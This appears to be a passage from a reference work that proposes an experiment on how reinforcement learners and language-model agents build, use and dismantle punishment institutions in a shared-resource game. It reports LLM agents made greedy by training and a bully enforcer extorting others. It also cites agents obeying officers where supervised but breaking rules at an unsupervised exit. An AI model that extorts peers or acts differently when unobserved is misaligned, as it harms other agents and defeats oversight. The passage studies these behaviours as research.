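A fair comparison of reinforcement learners and language-model agents needs one game in which agents can punish one another, set up a central enforcer and dismantle it. The experiment below is this reference's own proposal. Nobody has run it yet, but most of its parts come from existing studies.

Other researchers have begun to call for such work. In the 2026 position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that agents that behave well individually can still ruin a shared resource together. They want evaluators to test a model together with the rules it works under, which they call the "model-in-institution". Evaluators would vary the resource, the group's make-up, the form of enforcement and the ways of repairing cooperation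 after a breakdown. They add that the aim is not simply more cooperation. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) also calls for systematic comparisons and suggests starting with groups of agents that do scientific research.

### One game for all agents

Ten agents share a stock of up to 200 units. In each round, an agent can take up to 15 units, and whatever remains then doubles, up to 200. The group can therefore take 100 units a round indefinitely, which is 10 per agent. If nine agents take 10 and one takes 15, the stock runs out in the fifth round. If all ten take 15, it runs out in the second.

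The rules for handing over the right to punish come from an experiment with people. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, had groups of five play a public goods game in which each player began with one unit of punishment power. Players could give any part of it to others and change the allocation every round. A punisher paid 1 for each point of punishment, and each point reduced the target's earnings by an amount equal to the punisher's power.

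In the proposed game, each agent likewise starts with one right to punish, which it can keep, hand to another agent or take back. An agent that takes 15 units gains 5 more than its sustainable share. An agent with one right must give up 6 units to turn that gain into a loss, while an agent holding all ten rights can take away 10 units by giving up 1.

This discount gives agents a reason to centralise even if they do not care who keeps order, so a second version of the game removes it. In that version, each right lets its holder spend up to 3 units a round on punishment, and every unit spent takes one unit from the target. Agents that centralise only in the original version probably do so because of the discount.

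Agents can also pay into a fund. Each payer names the agent that may use its money, and that agent can spend it on punishment or keep it. If most payers name the same agent, they create a common fund with one enforcer, whereas naming several makes the arrangement polycentric. Everyone sees all payments, so agents can punish those that do not pay. In the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, the fund punished non-payers automatically in the later rounds.

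The agents cannot talk, because reinforcement learners trained from scratch have no language. The experimenter supplies the list of actions and a perfect record of every harvest. The agents decide how much harvesting is too much, who is guilty, who punishes and who pays. If a central enforcer emerged, the agents would have assembled it from supplied parts, which is more than choosing a ready-made institution but less than inventing one.

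### Four kinds of agent

Plain learners are reinforcement learners trained from scratch, each with its own neural network. Their only reward is the number of units they end up with.

Norm-driven learners are the same, except that they also get the built-in bonus Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents for punishing those the group disapproves of. In that design, an agent earns the bonus only by punishing in person, which would give it a reason to keep its right to punish. In the proposed game, an agent therefore also earns the bonus when the holder of its right punishes someone the group disapproves of. The bonus should be small compared with what an agent can gain by harvesting. Vinitsky and colleagues once set it below the reward for eating an apple, and their groups still earned more than ordinary learners.

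Fixed language-model agents receive the same numbers as the learners, but as text, and a record of the last ten rounds. Their prompt sets their own final total as their only goal, to match the learners' goal.

Trained language-model agents start out the same as the fixed ones, but reinforcement learning then adjusts their weights to raise that total. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) did this with several open models in three two-player games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose actions they called A and B. Ordinary training made the models greedy in all three games, although they had all started out fairly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma.

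Piche and colleagues also tried a training method that accounts for how an agent's choices affect its partner. It mostly produced agents that cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors, although two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents. The proposed experiment should use both this method and plain learning, because a result from only one might reflect the training algorithm more than the game. This method requires access to the other agents' rewards during training, which the plain learners do not have.

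These four groups allow three comparisons:

- Plain and norm-driven learners differ only in their motive to punish.
- Fixed and trained language-model agents differ in whether the game's reward has changed their weights.
- Plain learners and trained language-model agents pursue the same reward, but only the language models begin with knowledge of institutions.

The experimenter can train the groups that learn until their behaviour settles, then test all four groups on the same 100-round episodes, although it is impossible to give all four the same amount of experience.

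### Controls

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Calling the actions A to E instead of "punish" or "fund" | Language models build a centre because the words recall a familiar story |
| Stating the payoffs in one version and hiding them in another | Language models work out or recall a strategy from the description instead of learning it through play |
| Rewording the prompt and shuffling the order of the options | The result depends on one phrasing |
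| Starting some groups with one agent holding all the rights and others with one right each | The final arrangement is simply the one the agents began with |
| Announcing the last round in one episode out of ten | Agents punish only because it will benefit them later |

The first three controls apply only to language models. The learners never read a description of the payoffs, so the version with hidden payoffs matches their situation most closely.

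An experiment on naming shows why the first two controls must stay separate. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) kept the agents, their goals and their task the same and varied only the rule for who would be eliminated if three agents failed to contribute enough to reach a shared target. When the prompt stated that the poorest agent would be eliminated, GPT-5.1 agents let a poorest agent be eliminated in 81 per cent of one-round games. When Chen deleted that sentence but kept the rule, the figure fell to 22 per cent.

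Because the payoffs were the same, Chen attributes the difference to naming a victim. But deleting the sentence also removed information. A richer agent that knows the poorest will go has little reason to contribute, whereas one that doesn't know who will go may contribute to protect itself. In a separate test over three rounds, replacing dramatic words with plain ones while keeping all the information hardly changed the result (84 per cent, against 87). An experiment that changed the names and hid the payoffs at the same time could not separate the effect of wording from the effect of information.

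Rewording the prompt affects some models more than others. Huynh and colleagues tested two rewordings of their shared-pool game. One lowered Grok 4.20's average contribution from 35 units to 21 but hardly changed the other four models' contributions. Deleting two hints about splitting the target equally raised Qwen3-235B's contribution from 18 units to 35. A finding that appears under only one prompt may therefore be due to that prompt's wording.

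The two starting arrangements resemble the paired starts that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used to study delegation. In the proposed game, every training and test episode begins with the assigned arrangement, and agents can take back their rights from the first round. The assigned start matters most for plain learners, which may never discover a central enforcer by trial and error but might keep one that already works.

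Before testing whole groups, the experimenter should place each kind of agent among nine scripted ones, as Huynh and colleagues did with five scripted partners. If the nine have handed their rights to a reliable enforcer, an agent that understands the game should stop overharvesting. An agent that keeps overharvesting may not understand the institution, so its behaviour in a group would be weak evidence of which arrangement it prefers.

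### A measure for each job

| Job | Measure |
|---|---|
| Saying what is forbidden | The harvest above which each agent starts to punish, and how closely the agents' limits agree |
| Detecting violations | None in the main version, because the program reveals every harvest. If each agent sees only three others, the share of overharvests that lead to any punishment |
| Deciding guilt | How often agents that hold rights treat the same offender alike |
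| Punishing | How concentrated punishment is, and how concentrated the rights to punish are |
| Paying | Each agent's share of what the group spends on enforcement, including payments into a fund |

Measuring who punishes separately from who pays for it can reveal a mixed arrangement. If one of ten agents does all the punishing but all ten finance it equally, punishment is fully centralised while its funding is fully dispersed.

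Concentration can be calculated as a sum of squared shares. Economists use the same sum to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. If agent *i* is responsible for a share *s<sub>i</sub>* of all punishment, concentration is

*C* = *s*<sub>1</sub>² + *s*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *s*<sub>10</sub>².

If ten agents punish equally, *C* is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If one agent does 91 per cent of the punishing and the other nine do 1 per cent each, *C* is 0.91² + 9 × 0.01² = 0.83. If one agent does all the punishing, *C* is 1.

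This measure is misleading when punishment is rare, which is what successful enforcement leads to. A single punishment always gives a concentration of 1. If *n* punishments fall to ten equally active agents at random, *C* averages 0.1 + 0.9/*n*, which is 0.28 for five punishments and 0.11 for a hundred. A better measure is the chance that two different punishments came from the same agent. If agent *i* punished *x<sub>i</sub>* times, this is

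Σ *x<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

which averages 0.10 in this case for any *n* above one. If a group hardly punishes at all, the distribution of rights is more informative, because an agent can hold nine rights without having to use them.

### An authority or a bully

A high concentration of punishment does not show that the group has an authority. One agent might do 91 per cent of the punishing because the others trust it with the task, because it attacks anyone who harvests as much as it does, or because it is better at punishing and the rest leave the task to it. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, found that people tacitly left punishment to the strongest member of the group, even when that member lost money by punishing.

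In the human experiment by Gross and colleagues, the concentration of power by itself explained little of the change in contributions. They paired each of 27 groups that could transfer power with a twin group, whose members received the same amounts of power each round but had no say in who held it. Contributions rose slightly over time in the groups that chose whom to empower but declined in the twin groups, where the decline did not differ significantly from that in groups whose members all kept equal power. The proposed experiment should include such twin groups for each kind of agent.

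Even among the 27 groups that could choose, cooperation increased in only 17. The successful groups gave power to someone who had reliably punished free-riders, while the others often did not. These powerful players also tended to earn less than the rest of their group, so they were not motivated by money.

Five tests help to distinguish the possibilities.

| Test | Authority | Bully | Strong volunteer |
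|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Others hand over their rights and leave them there | Others keep their rights, or give them up under threat | Others keep their rights but rarely use them |
| Funding | Others cover the enforcer's costs | Others pay to avoid attack | The volunteer pays |
| Wrongful punishment | Rare | Common | Rare |
| Welfare after costs | Higher than without enforcement | Possibly high, but unequal | Higher than without enforcement |
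| After removal | Order breaks down briefly, then a new enforcer takes over | The others are better off | Order breaks down until someone else steps in |

The experimenter can detect threats by comparing agents that harvested the same amount. If the enforcer punishes agents more often when they kept their rights or refused to pay than when they gave in, the apparent deference is a result of extortion.

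The funding test should record whether payments only cover the enforcer's costs or let it make a profit. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when bystanders earned money by punishing, the people they punished contributed less to others afterwards. They argue that pay makes it harder to read punishment as a sign of what the group disapproves of.

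Punishment is wrongful if the punished agent did not overharvest. The experimenter can judge overharvesting by the sustainable limit of 10 units and, separately, by the limit the group seems to enforce. An enforcer that penalises anyone who takes more than 8 units may be consistent, but it makes the group poorer than it needs to be.

Welfare is the total harvest minus what agents spend on punishment and what punishment takes from its targets. Payments into a fund are transfers, so they don't count as a loss until someone spends them on punishment. Welfare excludes the norm-driven learners' private bonus.

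A group can harvest a high total even when one agent bullies the others. If one agent takes 15 units a round and intimidates the other nine into taking 9 each, the group harvests 96 units and the stock lasts. A fair group would harvest only 4 more, so the experimenter must report each agent's income as well as the total.

### Removing the enforcer

The removal test comes from research on animals. In "knockout" experiments, Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006), in *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, temporarily removed dominant macaques that policed the others in a large captive group. According to Scientific American's *Monkey Police Provide Social Stability*, no other monkey took over the policing, and removing a low-ranking monkey had no effect on the group's social network. Removing the low-ranking monkey served as a control, because losing any member might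 have disturbed the group.

A simulation allows a cleaner version of this test. At round 50, the experimenter makes three copies of the whole group and keeps running them. The first copy continues unchanged. In the second, the main enforcer can no longer punish, hold other agents' rights or receive payments. In the third, a randomly chosen agent loses these powers instead. Both the enforcer and the randomly chosen agent keep harvesting, since removing either one would reduce pressure on the stock. Any rights they held from other agents return to the original owners.

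If overharvesting rises after the group loses its enforcer, then falls as the group empowers a new one, the role of enforcer has outlasted the agent who held it. If overharvesting rises and stays high, order depended on that one agent. If it doesn't change, the norm either no longer needs enforcement or never did. The group's behavior before it had an enforcer can help distinguish these two cases.

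Agents that learn by training should be tested once with their weights frozen and once with further training. The frozen test shows whether they already know how to replace an enforcer, and the test with training shows whether they can learn to.

The closest test with language models is weak. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) say that none of the earlier work they reviewed examined whether compliance recovers after enforcement ends partway through a simulation. They put ten agents in a small town where a fire gave some of them a good reason to break traffic rules. Scripted officers told agents at certain junctions to hold back. The next day, with no fire and no officers, agents broke the rules 4 to 9 per cent of the time, about as often as after a fire without officers.

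But the fire ended along with the enforcement, so the agents no longer had much reason to break the rules. Yehia and colleagues also wrote the rules themselves and instructed each agent to comply unless it judged a violation sufficiently justified. A comparison during the fire is more informative. GPT-4o agents followed the officers' instructions 94 per cent of the time at supervised junctions, but at an unsupervised exit they broke the rules about as often as when there were no officers. To test the effect of removing enforcement properly, the experimenter would have to withdraw the officers while the fire was still burning. The commons game avoids this problem because the temptation to overharvest remains after the enforcer loses its powers.

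### How many runs are enough

Each run counts as one observation, because ten agents in one group share a history and influence one another. For agents that learn by training, each run needs a newly trained population.

Before starting, the experimenter has to define when a run counts as having ended centralised. One reasonable rule is that, over the last 20 rounds, a single agent holds the rights of at least five others and the concentration of rights is above 0.4. The concentration is 0.40 when one agent holds six rights and four others hold one each, so the rule requires slightly more than that.

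Suppose that 80 per cent of runs end centralised with one kind of agent and 40 per cent with another. The number of runs needed for each condition is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²,

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two proportions and *p̄* is their average. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 per cent, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 0.8 and 0.4, the result is 22.3, or 23 runs per condition. With ten runs, a common number in this field, the chance of detecting even this large difference is only about 44 per cent. Telling 80 per cent from 60 would take 82 runs.

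Four kinds of agent and two starting arrangements make eight conditions, or 184 runs. Testing neutral names, hidden payoffs and two rewordings separately, on both kinds of language-model agent and from both starts, adds 16 conditions and brings the total to 552 runs. The twin groups and the version without the discount would add more, and combining all the controls with one another would take over a thousand runs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that evaluating groups quickly becomes complex and costly, so a sensible plan would be to choose one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

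A claim about language models in general would require repeating these runs with several models. Of the five rules Chen compared, eliminating the richest agent was the safest for Gemini 3 Pro but the least safe for four of the other six models.

### Which result would favour which explanation

If all four kinds of agent end with the same arrangement whichever of the two they start with, the game's payoffs probably explain it. If groups instead tend to keep the arrangement they started with, that starting point matters more than the kind of agent.

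Suppose fixed language-model agents centralise enforcement and plain learners do not. If the language models do so only when the actions have familiar names, they are probably following associations from their training text. If they also do so with neutral names and hidden payoffs, general knowledge of institutions or better reasoning becomes a more likely explanation. Neutral names cannot fully separate these explanations, because a model may recognise the game from its structure.

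Training the language models further would show whether their arrangement serves their own interests. If the trained models take back their rights and stop paying, the fixed models were probably following a habit that did not benefit them individually. If the trained models keep the centre, it probably does benefit them, and plain learners may have failed to discover it. The groups that start with a centre help check this, because plain learners would keep the centre if they had only failed to discover it and dismantle it if they had a reason to avoid it.

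Running the experiment with norm-driven learners tests how much motive matters. If they punish offenders but don't hand over their right to punish to a central enforcer, then wanting to punish is enough to produce peer enforcement but not central enforcement. If they centralise where plain learners do not, then the plain learners failed to centralise mainly because they lacked that motive.

Existing results suggest that plain learners will rarely punish and that ordinary training will make language models greedier. The second prediction is less certain because the agents that Piche and colleagues trained played in pairs and could not give up some of their own reward to punish or delegate that power to anyone else.
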